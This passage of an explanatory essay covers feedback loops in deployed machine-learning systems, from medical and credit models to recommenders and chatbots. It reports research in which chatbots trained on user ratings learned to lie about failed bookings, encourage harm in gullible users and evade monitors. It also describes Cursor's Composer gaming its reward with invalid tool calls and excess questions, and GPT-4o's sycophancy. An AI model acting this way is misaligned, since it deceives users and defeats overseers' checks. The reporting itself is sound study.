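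The 15-point figure came from the simulation, but a real bank would have to find it. Valdrighi and colleagues state that a bank with a fixed cut-off cannot determine this number from accepted applicants alone. In another experiment, they estimated it from a small set of applicants whom the lender accepted at random. So the bank must either make assumptions about people it has never lent to or lend to some of them.

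### Treatments that rewrite the record

Hospital records can mislead a model even when they include every patient's outcome, because doctors acted on earlier predictions. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain warning sign die under ordinary care and 20 die with extra care. A model learns the 40% risk and alerts the doctors, whose extra care reduces the deaths to 20. When the hospital retrains the model on those records, the new version predicts a 20% risk. If the alert threshold is 30%, the alerts stop and deaths return to 40. The next retraining restores the alerts. Each version fits its data correctly, but the data don't show whether a surviving patient was never in danger or was saved because of the alert.

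Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in a study that ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. The main measure was specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. They tried three arrangements:

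- A hospital uses a mortality model and retrains it once. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.
- A hospital uses a kidney-injury model and later builds a mortality model from the resulting records. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital introduces both models at once. Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The second arrangement is a problem for any constraint on a single learner's updates, because the mortality model had never been in use and a different model had affected its data. Vaid and colleagues recommended that hospitals track how and when predictions influence decisions, because most proposed remedies need that information. The results come from simulated changes to care, so the percentages in practice would depend on how doctors respond.

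Retraining can also entrench a self-fulfilling prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative case involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. A hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0%. The original prediction was one percentage point below the cut-off, but it now looks beyond dispute. If the machines improve, this group's records won't show it, because these patients never receive ECMO.

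The evidence can disappear even if the prediction doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "operative" when it alters how the outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. Suppose a patient would have died with or without treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment because they expect him to die, his death can't confirm that they were right to do so.

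### Higher accuracy and more deaths

Hospitals often check a deployed model by measuring its *discrimination*, how well it ranks patients who will have an outcome above those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

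*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUC rises. In the main example, a cancer centre gives all its end-stage patients radiotherapy and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predictions, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

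An invented example shows what happens to the AUC. There are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does not affect survival for patients with slow tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors, slow tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model looks better because the gap between the groups has widened. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

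The AUC can also fall because treatment is working. If doctors had treated nobody before and then used a model to treat the patients at highest risk, successful treatment would bring those patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's, and the model's ranking would get worse. A hospital that withdrew the model for poor performance would then end a treatment policy that worked. The direction of the change in AUC can reveal harm only if we also know whether the predicted outcome is desirable and whom doctors treated before. Even then, the proof covers only a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the old policy treated everyone or no one.

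*Calibration*, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, does change in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted 40% survival for fast tumours, and the centre now observes 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed treatment in any way that affected outcomes. A loss of calibration therefore signals that something changed, for better or worse. But retraining removes this signal. Once the centre refits the model to the new records, the prediction for fast tumours becomes 20%, which matches the observed rate again, and the model is what work on performative prediction calls stable.

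### Models that learn from their own output

Generative models can lose evidence more directly. People publish text that a language model wrote, companies collect it from the web, and the next model trains on it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described *model collapse*, in which models degrade as each generation learns from the output of the one before. According to ACP Internist, an editorial published alongside Vaid's study compared the drift of clinical models to this effect.

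Random sampling alone can destroy evidence, even when every model learns the word frequencies in its training data exactly. If one of 100 training sentences contains a rare word, a model that learns this 1% frequency and writes 100 new sentences has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of never using the word. If the next model trains only on those sentences, the word is permanently lost. If p is the share of sentences that contain the word, p(1 − p) measures how much sentences vary in whether they contain it, and is zero when all or none do. When each model trains only on 100 sentences from the previous one, this variation falls on average by 1% per generation and halves after 69 generations.

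Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that collapse depends on throwing the earlier data away. If developers keep the original data and add each generation's output to them, the models need not collapse. The imaginary sentences behave this way too. When the pool holds k batches of 100, the newest batch is only 1/k of it, and the average loss of variety in that round is 1/(100k²). Over all future rounds, the losses add up to about

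$$\frac{1}{100}\left(\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\cdots\right)\approx 0.0064$$

so the pool never loses more than about 0.6% of its variety on average. Replacing the data would eventually lose all of it.

Accumulating data prevents collapse, but it doesn't restore the original word frequencies. Drawing sentences from a pool and adding more like them is the same process as the policing urn with equal rates. The rare word survives, but its share typically ends about 0.8 percentage points away from the original 1%, which is a large error for such a rare word.

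The two findings are compatible because they describe different ways of storing data. A company that archives all its text is closer to the second, although its training costs grow with the archive. Systems that need fresh data are closer to the first. Cursor needs new data from each version of its model, in 2020 Google shortened the history its traffic forecasts use, and the simulated PredPol trained on the last 180 days. In the rare-word example, any fixed-length window eventually loses the word unless sentences from outside keep reintroducing it.

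### Checks that use the same records

A fixed constraint usually includes a measurement, and the easiest measurements to collect come from the feedback loop the system is part of. The bank in Valdrighi's example would satisfy any cap on defaults, however low, and the cancer centre would satisfy a rule that the AUC must not fall. Such rules are close to current practice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance.

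Better statistics can't always fix this. Suppose 30% of the transplant patients at one hospital would survive with ECMO, but none would at another. Neither hospital gives them ECMO, so the records are identical. Any check that uses only those records must give the same result for both hospitals, even though withholding ECMO causes deaths only at the first.

Other harms do show up in the records. At the cancer centre, deaths among patients with fast tumours rose from 60 to 80 in every 100. A rule about deaths would have caught this harm, which a rule about accuracy missed. The rule would need to use the death rate from before the model was introduced, because a baseline updated with each year's records would come to include the extra deaths. Even then, other changes in care could hide or mimic the model's effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a trial in which only some caregivers,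 chosen at random, receive the model.

Counting deaths among patients who didn't get ECMO isn't enough, because it can't show who would have survived with it. Without evidence from elsewhere, doctors can only find out by treating a few patients who are predicted to die. A rule that forbids ECMO below 10% predicted survival prevents the treatment that could show the prediction is wrong.

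## When changing people or data improves the score

In the urn model, a district gets more patrols because officers recorded crime there before. The update rule does not depend on whether the extra patrols made crime easier to predict, so the drift is a side effect of fitting. Training can also favour a change in the environment because the change raises the score. Repeated retraining did not find such a gain in the coin example, but other training procedures can, and a designer can switch to one of them without changing the objective.

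### Incentives that an outer loop reveals

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a system causes in the data it receives. They don't consider such change bad in itself. For example, a good collision alarm makes collisions rarer, as its designers intended. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning what readers like, but it can also do so by making readers more predictable or driving the unpredictable ones away, which its designers didn't intend.

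An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that wouldn't. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. An incentive can therefore be present in a well-behaved system, and a change to the training procedure can reveal it.

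To find out which procedures do this, Krueger and colleagues built two very small environments, which they call unit tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives a total average squared error of 2. Predicting slightly over 0.5 for the first number raises its error to about 1.25 but then cuts the second's to zero, for a total of about 1.25.

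Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, adjusts the predictions to reduce the error on the current step. Predicting zero gives a lower error on that step than predicting 0.5, and the calculation leaves out the easier data that follow, so the incentive to make the data easier stays hidden.

Population-based training adds an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and, after each interval, replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth, weights included. It then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. If one learner happens to predict above 0.5, its next score improves and the outer loop copies it. The loop chooses which learners to copy by score alone, whether they did well by predicting or by changing what they had to predict.

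The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers want a *myopic* agent, which considers only the current reward, and such an agent should defect. An agent that cooperates is giving up current reward to improve its future environment.

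Without an outer loop, learners almost always passed both tests, but with population-based training and large populations, they often failed. Agents cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step, seemingly before cooperation could benefit them. This happened because an agent's current policy usually matches its last move. An agent that switches to defection gains half a point once. If it keeps defecting, it scores −0.5 while steady cooperators score 0, so the outer loop stops favouring it.

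The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that came with it. An agent that usually repeats its last action will mostly have cooperated after cooperating and defected after defecting, which makes cooperation look better than it is for a myopic agent. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning agent whose objective excluded future rewards cooperated most of the time. This required specially chosen starting conditions, and without them the agent always learned to defect. Even so, an objective that ignores future rewards doesn't guarantee a myopic learner.

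Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers a topic raises their interest in it, and readers who like what they see return more often. Both effects occur with any recommender. When an outer loop that selected for accuracy was added, predictions improved sooner, the readership changed faster and readers' interests moved further. The extra shift appeared only in learners with over 60% accuracy, so a trial with a weaker early version could miss it.

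A company can also act as an outer loop by trying several versions of a model on its users and keeping the one with the highest engagement, which selects on the score alone. One such choice is weak selection, but a company that chooses every release this way repeats the copying step of population-based training more slowly.

### Swapping environments between learners

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. Suppose ten traffic models serve ten similar towns and move to a new town every night. If one model makes its town's drivers more predictable, this raises the score of the model that arrives the next day instead of its own, so selection no longer favours the first model for making the change. The rotation must be long enough that no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop next compares scores.

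In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. It worked less well with small populations and short intervals between the outer loop's comparisons. With ten learners compared after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping failed on the simulated news site. The copies began with the same readers but diverged, so what worked in one copy could be wrong in another. Swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and without that training, it made learning worse. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, which would be hard to ensure when readers share one national news cycle.

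### Recommenders that move their users' tastes

Changing users can improve a system's score even without an outer loop, if the objective covers a long period. Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to train recommenders for long-term engagement. Because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a recommender can get the most engagement over time by first moving users towards the easier tastes.

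Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. Their tastes started near 130 degrees. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users' tastes strongly towards one spot. A myopic recommender did the same, but much more weakly.

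Carroll and colleagues judged these shifts by valuing the items users chose in three ways. The first uses users' tastes at the time, which is ordinary engagement. The second uses their initial tastes. The third uses the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The researchers also trained a long-term recommender to maximise all three measures with equal weight.

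| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-term | Long-term, all three measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its items scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial tastes. The version trained on all three measures corrected this, but its engagement was about 30% lower.

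A real company can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on 7,500 simulated histories of recommendations and choices, and used it to predict how a new recommender would affect users before deployment. These estimates ranked the long-term recommenders correctly but were sometimes far too high. One recommender had a true total of 3.36 on the three measures but an estimated total of 7.17, so a fixed constraint that rejected estimates below 5 would have approved it.

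The researchers chose the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and they note that this would not happen in every real setting. They wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate tastes in practice.

### Chatbots that train on approval

A chatbot can influence its score more directly, because the person it answers may also rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained for safety. In each round, other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then retrained the model, using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, and repeated the process with the new model.

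They tried four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy sessions, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings to replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking sessions, the booking tool failed and users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
- In advice sessions, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who did so had a good experience and rated later replies more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks.
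- In political sessions, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The original model's behaviour was almost entirely acceptable, except in some of the advice sessions, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

Realistically, not every therapy user rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. They gave these users background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat everyone else properly. This scored higher than treating all users the same way, which would have lost approval from one group or the other.

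Such targeting is hard to detect with average measures. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were often unchanged after the training. In the 2% case, they didn't differ from the original model's at all. Williams and colleagues conclude that a test must use conversations like those in the training data, which an outside evaluator generally doesn't have.

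Their attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce it but improved the model's benchmark scores. They also had a second model veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. This often helped, but in the booking sessions the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, which the second model was worse at recognising. The veto was a fixed constraint on the training data, and the remaining incentive favoured behaviour that the veto didn't cover.

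Williams and colleagues also had models write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that looks for openly stated bad intentions would find few.

The experiments involved no real people, and the researchers describe the advice sessions as unrealistic. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models can learn through training to win approval than that they can learn to change people over months. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real annotators. Paid annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about which annotator will rate it.

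### GPT-4o in April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI made a related mistake with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

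OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The GPT‑4o update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

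A modest change in weights can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the candid reply wins by 0.06. If the primary signal's weight falls to 70% and that of user ratings rises to 30%, the flattering reply wins by 0.02.

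OpenAI had several checks, and the update got through all of them:

- Its standard test sets gave generally good results, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
- In A/B tests, which compare versions on small groups of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

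OpenAI gave more weight to users' reactions in the A/B tests than to the testers' doubts, so it launched the update. But the A/B tests were a poor independent check because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model to win. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured whether the model followed that rule.

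By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future releases over behavioural problems, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. Release decisions will therefore depend more on human judgement, so a company can no longer fully set the limit in advance.

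The episode is evidence that training on approval can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer doesn't want. It doesn't show that the model steered people, because neither account reports whether the model changed what its users wanted or believed.

### Later evidence on approval and engagement

Other developers have since trained chatbots on user reactions and tested them on live users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), published the same month as OpenAI's longer account, describes chatbots trained to earn "Love" reactions, with at least a million prompts for each version. It reports that a moderate version raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7% and an aggressive one by 28%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, which nobody had intended to reward.

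By contrast, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, argues that real user feedback reduces the risk of exploitation because it reflects people's actual preferences. The usual alternative is a reward model, a learned stand-in for users' judgements whose errors training can exploit. In live tests, training on feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the reward model. But watch time rises whether a recommender finds what people like or moves them towards what is easy to supply, so these results can't settle the question Carroll and colleagues raised in 2022.

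Competition may add to the pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On simulated social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These effects appeared even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful.

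Evidence from real conversations is more modest but supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines feedback from users of the chatbot Claude.ai. A small minority of conversations had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in ways the user might later regret, and these received thumbs-up ratings at above-average rates. A model trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred replies with more of this potential. The paper suggests that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to what people want, or that people may really want to defer to the chatbot.

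### Which wants should count

A designer who prevents people from deferring to the system overrides their wishes if they want to defer. But those wishes are weak evidence that the system serves them well if the system produced them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem with a model in which a system's actions can change how a person values those actions.

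Let $w_t$ be the person's wants at step t, and let $R_w(t)$ be the value that someone with wants w places on what happens at that step. With fixed wants, the system should simply maximise the total. With changing wants, there are several totals, including

$$\sum_t R_{w_t}(t), \qquad \sum_t R_{w_0}(t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t R_{w_H}(t)$$

which use the person's wants at each moment, at the start and at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious flaw in each.

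| Wants that count | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Those at each moment | Creating wants that are easy to satisfy can pay |
| Those at the end | Changing the person can pay even within a single step |
| Those at the start | The system can lock people into old wants, or make them unhappy in pursuit of them |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and harmful influence remains possible |
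| Those at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, still pay |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| All sets the person could come to have, each of which must favour the system over inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

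The main example is Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first piece of conspiracy material at −100, but after his conversion he rates each further piece at +100. If the system is scored by what Bob wants at each moment, converting him raises its score once it plans at least three steps ahead. If it is scored by what he wanted at the start, it doesn't convert him. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, this second way of scoring leads the system to keep him one, and to pull him back if he begins to lose interest.

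Serving a person's initial wants can also lead to a change that nobody would welcome afterwards. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it serves only his original ambition.

Making the system myopic helps with some kinds of influence and not others. A system that plans only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, because the gain comes later. It still has an incentive to show clickbait, which raises engagement now but reduces trust later. A longer planning horizon takes that loss into account, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons, according to Carroll and colleagues. They also prove, for simple cases where a person can change only once and can't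 change back, that influence always improves the score over a long enough horizon if the person's average ratings afterwards can exceed the best average available without the change.

But some influence is good. People use educational software and therapy chatbots because they want to change, and a rule against all influence would forbid much of what makes such systems useful. Krueger and colleagues likewise avoid rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences as they are, since good arguments and evidence ought to change them.

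The last objective in the table tries to allow for this by permitting influence that every version of the person would prefer to having no system. A reading tutor might qualify if neither the reluctant pupil nor the later reader would rather have gone without it. The rule fails when the versions disagree, as they do for Bob. Suppose a child rates each music lesson at −100 at first and at +100 once she has learned to play. Her ratings match Bob's, so a rule that uses only ratings must treat the two cases alike, although most people would call her teacher's influence good and the recommender's bad.

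A designer could instead judge the means of influence, for example by forbidding deception, but that requires definitions that are hard to write in advance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training a model to give true answers requires developers to define truth, and the training can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wants should count.

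Letting people set their own limits doesn't avoid the problem. In another example from the same paper, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may have changed her mind for good reasons, or the assistant may have soothed her worries about her health because it had learned in training that this made her more satisfied. Her request would be the same in either case. A company that regularly asks users what they want and retrains on the answers can't rely on this to correct the system, because users the system has already changed may ask for more of the same.

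## How a fixed rule stops doing its job when conditions change

Alice's rule about fast food failed because she could cancel it. A town council can impose a rule that neither the traffic app nor its drivers can cancel, and the rule may still stop serving its purpose. Suppose the council forbids the app to divert more than 200 cars an hour onto any one residential street. Even if the company obeys, such a rule can fail in four ways:

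- **The measure comes apart from the purpose.** The council counts cars because it cares about children crossing the road. If the app learns to prefer streets with few junctions, where cars go faster, the same 200 cars are more dangerous.
- **The system gains an action that the rule doesn't cover.** The app finds a short cut through a supermarket car park, which isn't a street.
- **The threshold suits only the old conditions.** A limit of 200 made sense for the number of streets that drivers were then willing to use.
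- **Nobody can meet the rule any more.** Suppose the council had limited all through traffic on a street, whoever sent it. After a year of diversions, 250 drivers an hour know the short cut and take it without the app. Even switching the app off wouldn't bring the street back under 200.

### A cap that nobody breaks

At launch, drivers are willing to use only five residential streets as short cuts because they consider the rest too narrow. The cap of 200 cars an hour per street therefore limits diverted traffic across the town to 1,000 cars an hour. Over time, drivers get used to following the app down narrow lanes, the router learns that they will, and 40 streets come into use. The cap now allows 8,000 cars an hour, and inspectors find no breach because each street is still within its limit.

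The cap helps cause this. Once the five streets are full, the next diverted car has to take a sixth, so a router scored on short trips does better with every new street that drivers accept.

No single cap per street works for both five streets and 40. With 40 streets, the council would need a cap of 25 cars per street to hold the total at 1,000, but with the five streets usable at launch, that cap would have allowed only 125 cars in all. A cap of 1,000 on the total would hold for any number of streets, but on its own it would let the app send all 1,000 cars down School Lane. The council needs both caps, but to know this at launch it would have had to suspect that the number of usable streets could change. It had no reason to suspect this from the traffic records, which had always shown five.

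### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern in past data is likely to collapse when policymakers start using it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind such collapses.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs even when no one reacts to the measure. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. When goal and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, luck accounts on average for half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean. Outcomes are then worse than the scores suggest, but higher scores usually still go with better outcomes. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough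 compared with extreme values of the goal, the very highest scores go with worse outcomes.

In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation no longer holds. For example, the relation between the street cap and the total was exact at five streets, but the router moved the town to 40. In *causal* Goodhart, the intervention itself changes the relation. A planner who builds enough windmills where the records show strong wind will slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to a planner who understood the original relation perfectly.

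*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. In the usual story, possibly a legend, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as an agent changing something that was constant or unobserved when the regulator designed the incentive. The car park case also fits this model, because it involves a new action that the rule doesn't cover. None of the four mechanisms covers a rule that nobody can meet, because they concern whether a measure tracks a goal, not whether anyone can reach it.

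In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimising a proxy starts to do harm, so developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation itself. They treat a harmful breaking point as the plausible default, but a lack of proof that optimisation is safe doesn't establish this. Even without that assumption, a rule-maker can't set a threshold just short of a point that nobody can find. They also leave out a model's effect on its own data because they consider the results on it too preliminary. This effect can move the breaking point after someone has found it.

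In his 1976 essay *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy. Economists estimated from past data how people consume, invest and set prices, then used the same estimates to simulate new policies. But people make those choices partly based on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the behaviour the economists had estimated.

His best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose output rises above its trend by half of any *unexpected* inflation:

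$$\text{output above trend} = 0.5 \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

If inflation has averaged 2% for years, people expect 2%, and in the records each extra point of inflation goes with an extra half a point of output. From this, a government that aims for 6% inflation every year would calculate a permanent 2% gain in output, but the gain disappears once people expect 6%. The old estimate was correct for the old policy. Lucas stresses that his objection is that the true relation between inflation and output changes when policy changes.

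He also explains why accurate forecasts don't show that the underlying behaviour has stayed the same. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, so their short-term predictions stayed accurate while the behaviour drifted. Nightly retraining could likewise keep the traffic app's forecasts accurate as the number of streets rose from five to 40, so a council that monitored accuracy would get no warning of the change.

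### What Composer learned from its users

A learner can also adapt to the fixed rules of a training pipeline. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. The company collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) from users' sessions with the current version. It turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs tests and releases the result. It can do this as often as every five hours. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the method raised the rate at which edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

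To read a file or run a command, Composer must issue a correctly formatted tool call. The pipeline discarded every example with an invalid call, which is a sensible way to clean data if invalid calls are accidents. But Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0. With a 30% chance of success, trying scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Cursor deliberately lets its Tab model score 0 by showing nothing, but it gave Composer a similar option by mistake. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how the team noticed the problem.

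The other exploit was harder to separate from good behaviour, because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking such questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The reward function kept favouring more questions no matter how many Composer asked, so the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

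*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set adversarial Goodhart aside because the models in its experiments weren't powerful enough to manipulate their own proxy. Composer's broken calls come close to such manipulation, although ordinary reinforcement explains them without any planning by the model.

Cursor claims that exploits are a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher, whereas people with work to finish are less forgiving, and each exploit becomes a bug report. The company's own cases only partly support this. A broken tool call presumably annoyed users, but the pipeline discarded the evidence. Cursor found the excess questions through its own monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues mention no complaints about them.

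The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a harder case for the claim because users' approval helped cause the sycophancy, though users also helped expose it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the episode, mentions that testers' instructions covered tone and style but not sycophancy, and that users complained about the update after its release. Those complaints were effective because people at the company read them, not because they lowered a reward.

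Cheating in simulations can sometimes be detected. In a May 2026 post on Composer 2.5, Cursor describes exercises in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Automated monitoring tools found both cases.

The claim is most plausible where users can easily see a failure, as with code that doesn't run. Cursor argues that a higher reward means a better model if "our reward truly captures what users want", but both exploits arose because the reward didn't.

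### A limit whose odds depend on the decision

Engineers who can tolerate a small risk of breach often write a *chance constraint*. Let x be the decision, ξ the uncertain conditions, g(x, ξ) the quantity to limit, γ the threshold and δ the tolerated probability of a breach. The constraint is

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big(g(x,\xi)\le\gamma\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

In the classical version, the probability $\mathbb{P}$ has no subscript because the decision $x$ doesn't affect the conditions. In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) let the probability depend on $x$. They look for a decision that produces conditions under which it is the best of the decisions that meet the constraint.

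Suppose the company wants to show the School Lane route to as many drivers as it can without exceeding the cap of 200 cars. When it shows the route to 200 drivers an hour, half of them take it, so its engineers calculate that they could show it to 400. But drivers trust a route more when they see others on it, and the share who follow it is 0.4 + 0.0005x, where x is the number of drivers who see it. At 400, 60% follow it and 240 cars arrive. The engineers refit and show the route to 333 drivers, and 189 cars come. They refit again and show it to 353, and 204 come. With further refits, the number of drivers shown the route settles at about 348, of whom about 57% follow it, which gives 200 cars. The data available at the time predicted that each plan would meet the cap, but two of the first three exceeded it.

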